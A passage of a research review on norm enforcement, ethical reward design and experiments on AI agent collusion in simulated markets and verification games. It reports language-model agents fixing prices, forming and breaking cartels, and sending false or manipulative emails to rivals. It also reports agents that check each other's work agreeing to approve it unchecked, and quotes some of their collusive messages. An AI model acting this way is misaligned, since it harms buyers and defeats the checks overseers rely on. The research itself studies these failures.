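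The metanorm also depends on the assumption that a single trait, vengefulness, governs both how often an agent punishes cheats and how often it punishes those who let cheating go unpunished. If the two could vary separately, an agent could save points by punishing only cheats and leaving the second kind of punishment to others, which is the same problem the metanorm was meant to solve. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without this link. A designer can write the link into an agent's code, but an owner who controls the code can remove it.

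None of this explains how punishment gets started. In a population where everyone else cheats every round, a lone punisher sees 9.5 cheats on average and loses 19 points a round punishing them. Each cheater loses only 4.5 points on average, so the punisher soon dies out. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that people often punish free-riders as a group, when doing so is worthwhile. In their model, punishers signal that they are willing to punish and do so only if enough others are willing too. A punisher with few allies therefore avoids most of the losses that would eliminate it in Axelrod's game.

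### Stable norms can be bad

The main objection to relying on such norms is that punishment can make almost any behaviour stable, whether or not it benefits the group. Boyd and Richerson (1992) show in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that this can happen when people punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them.

In Axelrod's model, each act of cheating takes 1 point from every other agent, but this harm doesn't affect whether an agent gains by cheating or looking away. Only the penalties and the chance of being seen matter. Suppose the rule requires every agent to throw away 3 points a round, to nobody's benefit. If the chance of being seen, *S*, is 0.5 and everyone is fully vengeful, an agent who keeps the 3 points expects to lose 85.5. An agent who thinks the rule is stupid and doesn't enforce it saves 2 points and expects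 to lose 81. Everyone obeys, and each agent ends up 3 points a round worse off than with no rule.

The folk theorem implies something similar about patient players. Here, nobody needs to be patient, and the group also punishes its own reformers. In this way, a team of agents could keep up a rule against reporting each other's mistakes.

Competition between groups may eliminate a rule that makes everybody throw away points, but it won't eliminate one that makes a group's members richer at other people's expense. If kettle sellers punish anyone who charges less than 18 dollars, and anyone who tolerates it, they will do better than sellers who compete on price, and buyers will pay more for kettles.

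A designer therefore needs a reason for choosing a norm other than how well it lasts. This could come from any of the four standards described earlier: law, a written norm, measured harm or the judgement of the people affected. The designer also needs to give members a safe way to challenge rules, because otherwise the penalties that protect good norms will protect bad ones just as well.

Woodgate (2025) points out in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that the existence of a practice does not show that it ought to exist. Norms that emerge among purely self-interested agents may be exploitative, so Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri had learning agents apply a principle as norms formed: the philosopher John Rawls's *maximin*, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. In simulations of berry harvesting, societies of these agents were fairer, had higher overall welfare and developed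 more cooperative norms than societies without the principle. But the result depends on whose welfare the agents consider, since sellers who applied maximin only among themselves could still overcharge every buyer.

### Designing the rewards

A designer can change what agents are rewarded for instead of waiting for them to punish each other. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) work out how to do this for agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, a method called *reinforcement learning*.

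They give each agent separate rewards:

- The *individual* reward, *R*₀, measures success at the agent's own task.
- The *normative* reward, *R*ₙ, is zero or negative and penalises breaking a moral requirement.
- The *evaluative* reward, *R*ₑ, is zero or positive and goes to praiseworthy acts.

The same act must earn the same ethical rewards whichever agent does it, and no act can earn both a penalty and a bonus. The agent learns from the combined reward

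*R* = *R*₀ + *w*(*R*ₙ + *R*ₑ),

where *w* is the *ethical weight*. The designer wants each agent to put ethics first, and then to do as well as it can for itself among the ethical options. The task is to find the smallest weight that makes this the agent's best strategy whatever the others do. A larger weight would also make ethical behaviour pay, but if it is excessive the agent may neglect its own task.

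Two agents can each be honest or cheat. An agent that cheats gains 2 points, and the other agent loses 3. The normative reward for cheating is −1, so the penalty equals *w*. The table gives the first agent's score, then the second's.

| Actions | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only the first cheats | 6, 1 | 5, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Only the second cheats | 1, 6 | 1, 5 | 1, 3 |
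| Both cheat | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

With no penalty, each agent does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they end up with 3 points each instead of 4. A penalty of 1 is too small to change this. At exactly 2, the agents do equally well either way, and above 2 they do better by being honest. If one agent could gain 5 points by cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 5, because a penalty that applies to everyone has to be large enough to deter the agent with the most to gain.

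The gain from cheating may also depend on what the other agent does. Suppose an honest agent facing a cheat gets −1 instead of 1. Cheating still gains 2 points against an honest agent, but it now gains 4 against a cheat. With a penalty of 3, both agents being honest is an equilibrium, but so is both cheating, so agents that start out cheating could keep cheating. Only a penalty above 4 makes honesty the best choice whatever the other agent does.

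This matters because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate each agent's weight on the assumption that the others already behave ethically, and use the largest. In the example above, their method would choose a weight just over 2, which is too low. They rule this out by assuming that any weight that makes ethical behaviour an equilibrium also makes it the best response to everything else. They prove that a large enough weight exists even without this assumption, as long as each agent has a single strategy that is ethically best whatever the others do, and best for the agent itself among the ethical strategies. However, their method may not find that weight without the assumption.

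### Apples and a donation box

The method was tested in a small game in which two agents gather apples on a grid of 12 squares. Each needs 10 apples to survive. When both reach the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Either agent can also give to or take from a donation box.

An agent earns 1 point for gathering an apple, loses 1 for giving one away, and loses 1 at every step while it has fewer than 10 apples. The normative reward is −1 for taking from the box when the agent has enough, and the evaluative reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple when the box has room. If the evaluative reward is multiplied by a weight *w*, a donation immediately brings 0.7*w* − 1 points, which is positive only if *w* is above about 1.4. The full calculation, which includes later rewards, gave a weight of 1.6 for the efficient agent and 2.6 for the other when the box held five apples. The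 designers used 2.6 for both.

The researchers trained the agents and then ran 50 simulations in each environment. The Gini ratio in the table measures inequality between the two agents, from 0 when they have equal numbers of apples to 1 when one has them all.

| Environment | Ethical weight | Apples, less efficient agent | Apples, efficient agent | Runs where both survived | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
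| Individual rewards only | none | 8.5 | 34.5 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box holds 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box holds 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box holds 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 100% | 0.08 |

With the ethical rewards, the efficient agent first secured its own 10 apples and then donated. The other agent took apples until it was safe and later began donating its own surplus, and neither agent had to sacrifice itself.

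Agents can instead treat ethics and their own goals separately and always put ethics first. In the researchers' test, both agents survived this way, though the efficient one ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted rewards. When the agents put their own goals first, only the efficient one survived. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer to change the environment because a designer may have no control over how other people's agents set their priorities.

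That is a good reason, but it assumes the designer can control the rewards. A company training its own agents can. The operator of an open marketplace can charge fines, but these will influence an agent only if its goals include keeping money. The operator will also miss some violations, whereas the game penalises every one. If an operator catches one cheat in four, the penalty for an act that gains 2 points must exceed 8 points to deter it. A later section covers tests of enforcement on language-model agents.

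The bigger difficulty is that the method works for any ethical reward with the right structure. A designer could define selling a kettle for less than 18 dollars as a moral violation, and giving that rule enough weight would make price-fixing each seller's best strategy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that agents would pursue a malicious designer's rewards as if they were good ones, and recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real use. An expert might catch the price-fixing rule, but very few people would still be choosing the values.

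### Ethics for the whole system

In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) propose giving more people a say. They argue for designing the *sociotechnical system*, which includes people and organisations as well as their agents, data and devices. Making each agent obedient isn't enough, because an agent may carry out an ethical instruction badly or an unethical one perfectly. The system also needs norms, and consequences for breaking them.

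They distinguish principals, who make decisions in the system, from the wider group of *stakeholders*, who have an interest in how it works. When a hospital transfers a patient, the doctor and nurse are principals, while the patient is usually only a stakeholder. In the kettle market, this would give buyers a say in the rules for sellers' agents.

One example is an agent that decides how loudly a phone should ring. The caller, the phone's owner, the people nearby and the library they are sitting in all have an interest in this decision. An agent that always puts safety before privacy might make the phone ring loudly for every call from a family member. The designers could simulate the agent before release and find that it often breaks the library's norms and attracts sanctions.

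Murukannaiah and colleagues would infer people's values from how they behave, which of the agent's acts they approve of, and which acts other people sanction. They distrust surveys because answers to hypothetical moral questions may not predict behaviour. Stakeholders would then negotiate over complete designs for the system by accepting an offer, rejecting it or proposing another.

This is a research agenda, and much of it had yet to be built when it was proposed. Learning values from behaviour has a weakness, since people who speed don't necessarily think speeding is right. The stakeholders also need a goal for the system as a whole, called its *systemic ethical posture*. A utilitarian posture maximises total welfare, while an egalitarian one minimises differences between people.

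The apple game shows how much can depend on this choice. With individual rewards only, the agents ended with 43 apples between them, compared with 27 when the box held 15. Someone who wanted the agents to hold as many apples as possible would choose the first environment, even though one agent usually failed to survive, while someone who wanted equality would choose the second. A utilitarian who also counted survival might choose the second too, so people who share a principle can still disagree about what to measure.

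### Ethics by agreement

Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, object to choosing ethical principles in advance. They argue that most attempts to build ethical machines assume one moral agent acting on one recipient. They expect responsibility to lie increasingly with several actors at once, and think ethical behaviour should then emerge from agreement among the agents.

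Agreements between agents suit situations that no single designer controls. Cars from a dozen makers may follow different moral rules but still have to settle who gives way at a junction, and no maker can set the rewards for all of them. Agents could also revise an agreement as conditions changed, so a designer would not have to anticipate every case.

But agents can agree at other people's expense, as two sellers' agents would if they settled on a price of 18 dollars. For this approach to produce ethical outcomes, somebody must decide who takes part, which acts are off limits and what happens if the agents can't agree. Those decisions require some of the advance design that Nallur and Collier hoped to avoid.

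### When people disagree

The proposals place the choice of values in different hands.

| Proposal | Who chooses the values | What happens when people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues | Whoever specifies the ethical rewards | They must settle it before training begins |
| Murukannaiah and colleagues | The stakeholders | They negotiate over the design of the system |
| Nallur and Collier | The agents, by agreement | The agents look for terms they can all accept |

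In *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) expect dilemmas wherever a system misjudges people's values or its norms conflict. They want agents to resolve these dilemmas consistently by applying principles from moral philosophy. Consistency would help the people affected, who could at least ask which principle an agent had applied and challenge it.

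Principles can also conflict. Suppose that if a phone rang in the library, its owner and the caller would each gain 6 points and five readers would each lose 2. Ringing would produce a net gain of 2 points, so a utilitarian agent would ring. An agent following maximin would stay silent, because the worst-off person would lose 2 points if it rang and nothing if it didn't. The agents disagree even though both have the same facts and understand everyone's preferences correctly.

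Woodgate reports that agents combining several principles produced fairer and more sustainable results in a berry-harvesting simulation than agents using only one. But someone still has to choose how to combine the principles, and the best way may depend on the situation.

Woodgate also distinguishes disagreements about facts, about preferences and about what is morally right. Each calls for a different response. If the library's readers doubt that a quiet ringtone would disturb them, they can test it. If some want silence and others don't mind noise, they can bargain, perhaps by setting aside a room for calls. But if they disagree about whether an urgent call justifies disturbing strangers, neither a test nor a bargain will show who is right. Woodgate warns that building one moral doctrine into an AI system may impose it on people who reasonably reject it. The library can still adopt a rule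 by a procedure that its readers accept as fair, and let those who lose the argument raise it again.

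## Experiments in simulated markets

Researchers have put agents into simulated markets to see whether they fix prices or lie to customers. Most people and most legal systems agree that sellers shouldn't do either, so markets avoid much of the moral disagreement that makes other cases hard. Buyers overpay when sellers' agents stop competing, and they may buy the wrong thing when agents compete by misleading them.

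### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the first clear demonstration that pricing programs can learn to collude without instructions. Their sellers used Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged in the last round. The entry, *Q*, estimates all the profit that will follow, with later profit discounted by δ. After each round, the program updates one entry:

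*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *p* the price charged and π the profit earned. The last term is the best entry in the new situation, *s*′, and α sets how far a single result moves the estimate.

Suppose both kettle sellers have been charging 18 dollars, with δ at 0.95 and α at 0.15. Holding that price earns 400 dollars a round, which is worth 400 / (1 − 0.95) = 8,000 dollars. One program's estimate for a cut to 17 is 8,100, so it cuts and earns 700. But its rival usually responds to a cut with low prices, so the best entry for the new situation is only 6,500. The new estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 8,100 + 0.15 × (700 + 0.95 × 6,500), or about 7,916. This is below 8,000, so the program will hold its price the next time both are at 18.

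The program also tries random prices now and then, because it can't learn about a price it never charges. Learning is slow because the table has 3,375 entries with two sellers and 15 possible prices, and the program must visit each entry many times. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although their prices began to rise much earlier. At one round a day, 100,000 rounds would take 274 years.

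Most later studies borrowed the market from this experiment. It is gentler than the kettle market, because the products differ slightly and a seller who charges a little more keeps some customers. Each unit costs 1 dollar. Two competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who controlled both would charge about 1.92. To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues used a profit index,

Δ = (π̄ − π*ᴺ*) / (π*ᴹ* − π*ᴺ*),

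where π̄ is the average profit per seller, π*ᴺ* the profit under competition and π*ᴹ* each seller's share of the monopoly profit. Competition scores 0 and monopoly scores 1. Kettle sellers who charge 18 dollars score about 0.8, since they earn 400 of a possible 500 dollars each. The Q-learning sellers usually ended up with prices somewhat below the monopoly level and far above the competitive one.

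High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have learned badly. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, short-sighted programs with no memory held back output even more than far-sighted ones did, though a program without memory can't punish a rival. To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues made one program undercut the other, then let both choose freely again. If the rival had ignored the cut, undercutting would have gone unpunished, and a program that had learned better would have undercut the high price. Instead the rival cut its own price, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier levels. With three or four sellers the programs colluded less, but still substantially.

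Not everyone accepts that such programs collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes work by other researchers showing that programs can appear to collude because they explored too little, and that a program's design can determine whether prices end up competitive. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the disagreement stems from how programs explore, and that those exploring at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their reply supports the original result, but it doesn't show that a business would use a program that takes so long to learn.

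### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. It could leave notes for itself but couldn't send messages to the other agent. The researchers told the agents to pursue long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that the rival was a program.

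The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. A profit prompt told agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". An undercutting prompt reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47. The average price was 1.69 with the undercutting prompt, while the profit prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and profits close to a monopoly's. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, since agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more.

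Agents with the profit prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether these statements kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The written plans therefore affect prices modestly, but the swap also erased the agent's other notes, which may account for some of the change.

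The punishments were also mild and did little to start a price war, though concern about one may have influenced the agents' pricing. With the profit prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's own price was about 1 cent lower in the next round. With the undercutting prompt, it was about a fifth of a cent lower.

Fish and colleagues also tried telling agents that profit now is better than profit later, which in theory should make collusion harder. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were a little under halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level.

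### Who raises prices and who profits

Competing shops may well buy their pricing agents from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, tested this situation with four sellers and the cheapest current models from four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. It ran 11 mixes of these models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

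The table covers the last 50 rounds. The buyers' index is 1 when buyers do as well as under competition, 0 when they do as badly as under monopoly, and negative when they do still worse. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' index | Settled runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
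| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.91 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 |

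Final prices depended heavily on opening prices. Gemini started at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, and then these two models almost stopped changing theirs. Gemini's price stopped at a higher level, so markets that included it tended to settle at a higher price.

In 14 of the 20 runs with the four GPT sellers, prices drifted up to between 2.80 and 3.20, far above what a monopolist would charge. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices. On average, buyers did worse than under monopoly, and the sellers earned less than under competition. A regulator who looked only at profits could mistake this for a competitive market.

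The seller that raised the price usually didn't gain the most from it. In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference shifted profit from Gemini to DeepSeek equal to about a quarter of the extra profit that collusion could bring. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek did better than Claude, Claude better than Gemini, and all three better than GPT. Fish and colleagues had seen the same pattern with a single model. When agents with the two different prompts competed, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. This complicates legal investigations, because the seller that led prices up may have gained little and the seller that gained most may never have raised its price.

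It isn't clear that these sellers were colluding in the sense Calvano and colleagues meant. A seller who cut to 1.50 while the other three held the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. Yet once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude seldom responded to an undercut by cutting their own. The study didn't run a deviation test, so prices may have stayed high more because the agents stopped looking for better ones than because the threat of punishment deterred them. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. Buyers would overpay either way, but a smarter seller would have a reason not to undercut only if its rivals punished it for doing so.

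The differences between mixes are also less certain than they appear in the table. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the profit index and same-model markets 0.40, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among the seven mixes, only the market with one seller of each model differed clearly from its same-model counterparts, and one of two statistical tests did not confirm that difference after correction for the seven comparisons. The Gemini and GPT mix scored 0.05 on the first day of the experiment and 0.65 on the second. The study used one prompt and cheap models, and its author expects the ranking of models to become outdated quickly.

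### More sellers and different sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* is the main sceptical study. It used a small open model from DeepSeek, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition. Two patient agents settled at a price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. The average price fell to 1.62 when one agent was told to care only about immediate profit, and to 1.58 when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices.

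Prices never settled when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program. The language model held its price steady to invite cooperation, while the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices. After 1,000 rounds, the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. The second figure is 8 per cent above the competitive price, although the paper says that this mismatch disrupts collusion entirely. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely helped buyers, who paid 1.78.

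The study also varied the number of sellers. The 1 − 1/*n* condition implies that collusion should get harder as sellers are added, and the results are partly consistent with this. The table compares the observed prices with the competitive and monopoly prices calculated from the market's demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Above competitive |
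|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price. Four took 542 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two, and five never settled. The paper reports prices only 11 per cent above the competitive price with four sellers and 3 per cent above with five. These figures are too low because the paper compares every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Extra sellers do seem to weaken collusion, but with five, buyers still paid about 15 per cent more than the competitive price. The true figure may be higher, since the observed price for five sellers is the average of the lowest price on offer.

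Collusion was harder to disrupt with GPT-5-mini. In five runs per condition, two patient agents settled at 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average fell to 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices, both still above the monopoly price. Differences between sellers lowered prices with both models, but protected buyers much less with GPT-5-mini.

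### Blaming the prompt or the toy market

A fair criticism is that the prompt produces these results. With GPT-5-mini, short-sighted agents charged about 1.05, less than half what patient agents charged. Simply telling patient agents to avoid collusion lowered their price to about 1.04, barely above cost. A later section covers whether such instructions work as a remedy.

The objection that these high prices depend on the prompt is weaker than it seems. Fish and colleagues got them with an instruction to maximise long-run profit, which an honest shopkeeper might well give. A shopkeeper who checked first might be reassured, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, it said it wouldn't. If an ordinary request is enough to produce high prices, their dependence on the prompt is a reason to worry about how people write prompts.

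The objection to toy markets is stronger. A real seller who charged $1.80 for something that costs $1 would attract new competitors, but these simulations don't let any in. Their costs also stay fixed, and every buyer sees every price. Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues varied demand at random and made one product better than the other, but they acknowledge that their market leaves out many real complications. The models may also have read about markets like this one in training. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* leaves open whether its agents reason their way to high prices or recall them from textbooks, because buyers pay the same either way. The difference matters more outside the experiment, since an agent that relies on a textbook may behave differently in a market unlike the textbook's. Data from real fuel and rental markets, which a later section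 covers, can help with this problem.

### When sellers can write to each other

Real agents can also send messages. In the pricing game where Anthropic's agents matched prices through a public listings board, three to eight agents each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Anthropic doesn't report the final prices or the number of runs, so the experiment shows that such agreements can happen quickly, but not how often they happen or how much they cost buyers.

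Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a richer simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, described in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026). Usually four agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with 500 dollars, pays 2 dollars a day in fees, buys stock from suppliers and sets its own prices. The agents can email each other, and trade money and goods. Andon Labs scores each agent on its own profit, and the instructions neither encourage nor forbid collusion.

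Several models have formed cartels in simulated markets. The technology news site Futurism reported one organised by Claude Opus 4.6. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the later Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. This improvement did not carry over to Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

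These cartels don't always hold. In a round from July 2026, the agents were buying drinks for 1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below 2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to 2.14, according to TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports the broken deal. Messaging made it easy to agree on a price, but the agents still had an incentive to undercut it. Sol finished first with about 7,400 dollars, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about 7,000 and Kimi K3 with about 3,200. One round can't show that Sol won because it broke the deal. At first, the undercutting saved buyers only one cent a bottle off the agreed price.

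### Competing by misleading

Sellers that compete hard can still harm buyers by deceiving them or the AI agents that shop for them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. The strategies complemented each other, so consumers were worse off even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

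In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated sales, elections and social media to measure how optimising language models to win over an audience affects both their success and their misconduct.

| Setting | Gain in success | Rise in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
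| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misconduct appeared even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. This fits the argument by Beale and colleagues that a search for the highest return favours unethical strategies when they are lucrative. Optimisation that rewards whatever persuades the audience can produce lies without anyone asking for them, because some lies are persuasive.

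The percentages are relative increases, so their seriousness depends on the starting rate. A rise of 188.6 per cent could take disinformation from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to about 58. Success and deception rose together, but that doesn't establish how much of the extra success came from deceiving people. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers might be harder or easier to fool.

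Li and colleagues looked for dishonesty that nobody had trained into the agents. They examined 2,583 emails between agents from 20 year-long runs of Vending-Bench Arena, which involved 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude over retail prices. A language model classified each email, and a separate program checked factual claims about, for example, prices and stock against the simulator's records. This is stronger evidence than a language model's opinion alone, at least for lies about facts that the simulator logged.

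Li and colleagues classified 12.6 per cent of the emails, or about 325, as misaligned. Every run included at least one such email, and about three quarters of the agents sent one. Most of these emails contained false claims, and collusion was less common. In one typical proposal to collude, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a rival to charge 2.50 dollars for standard items and 3.00 for water, to "keep margins healthy for everyone". The researchers counted such proposals whether or not anyone acted on them, much as competition law can treat an agreement between competitors as a violation even if they never carry it out.

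All these emails went to other sellers, so the false claims mostly wronged competitors, whereas the deceptive marketing in El and Zou's experiment targeted customers. Buyers may lose nothing when a seller lies to a rival about stock, but they will pay more if a price agreement holds.

More capable models weren't noticeably more or less honest, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that they took special advantage of weaker ones. Circumstances mattered more than capability. The odds that an agent would send a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high after it had received a misaligned email, and the odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when stock was low. Either condition would raise an average email's chance of being misaligned from about 13 to about 19 per cent. The researchers don't claim that one dishonest email causes another, since two agents in the same dispute might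 both start lying for separate reasons.

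## Experiments on collusion outside markets

Agents can also collude outside markets. For example, a company may have its agents check each other's code or records, and it loses that protection if they approve work without checking it. Researchers have tested whether agents start doing this without encouragement, and whether they accept offers of a secret advantage.

### A rule that nobody can follow

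Shi, Zhang and Yang designed a game for two language-model agents in a 2026 paper, *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, and Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, describe the game and build on it. A run has ten episodes, and each episode has four steps:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether some code has a bug, and saves its answer. The software keeps a complete log of what the agent did.
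2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with a limit of 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. It may accept only after receiving the other's complete log.
4. Each agent sees its reward and whether the two verdicts were right, then writes a private note for itself.

Five messages hold about 1,000 characters, but a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000. So the log never arrives, and an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

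The reward favours accepting. Each verdict that matches the true quality of the work earns both agents 10 points, regardless of the evidence behind it. When Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, the agents got 87 per cent of their tasks right. At that rate, two agents that always accepted would average 17.4 points each per episode, and two that always rejected would average 2.6. After most episodes, the second pair would also read that both their verdicts had been wrong.

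Penalising mistakes doesn't easily fix this. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ points. If work is correct with probability *p*, accepting without evidence still pays better whenever

λ < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

The extra penalty must exceed about 11 points when 87 per cent of the work is correct, 36 points at 95 per cent and 196 points at 99 per cent. It rises because the agents lose less by not checking when they make fewer mistakes.

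Shi and colleagues tested ten models. According to Cahyono, collusion appeared in 94 per cent of the runs and began in one of two ways. Some pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work. One Gemini agent in Cahyono's own runs proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other pairs, one agent privately relaxed the rule and began accepting work.

The 94 per cent includes any run in which both agents accepted at least once, so it doesn't show how often they accepted. Luo and colleagues calculated that frequency from the published runs for ten of the 50 task sequences.

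| Model | Episodes in which both accepted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

The agents' private notes often signalled the change. Among Qwen agents that were still rejecting, 64 per cent accepted in the next episode after writing a note that relaxed the rule, compared with 11 per cent after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97 per cent and zero. The notes may have caused the change, or discouraging feedback may have led to both the notes and the change.

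### Removing one cause at a time

Cahyono investigated what would end collusion once it had formed, using only the coding tasks, with two rounds of messages. Cahyono ran the experiment separately with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6-Luna. Once a pair had accepted each other's work in two episodes, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it several times with a different change each time, so that each pair could be compared with itself. There were 45 saved histories, 15 per model, and 1,325 runs in total.

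The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
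| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, one agent's memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It had apparently come to think the protocol required it to accept. Fines didn't reliably stop collusion either. An unexplained 10-point fine had no significant effect, and adding an explanation lowered collusion sharply only in GPT-6-Luna.

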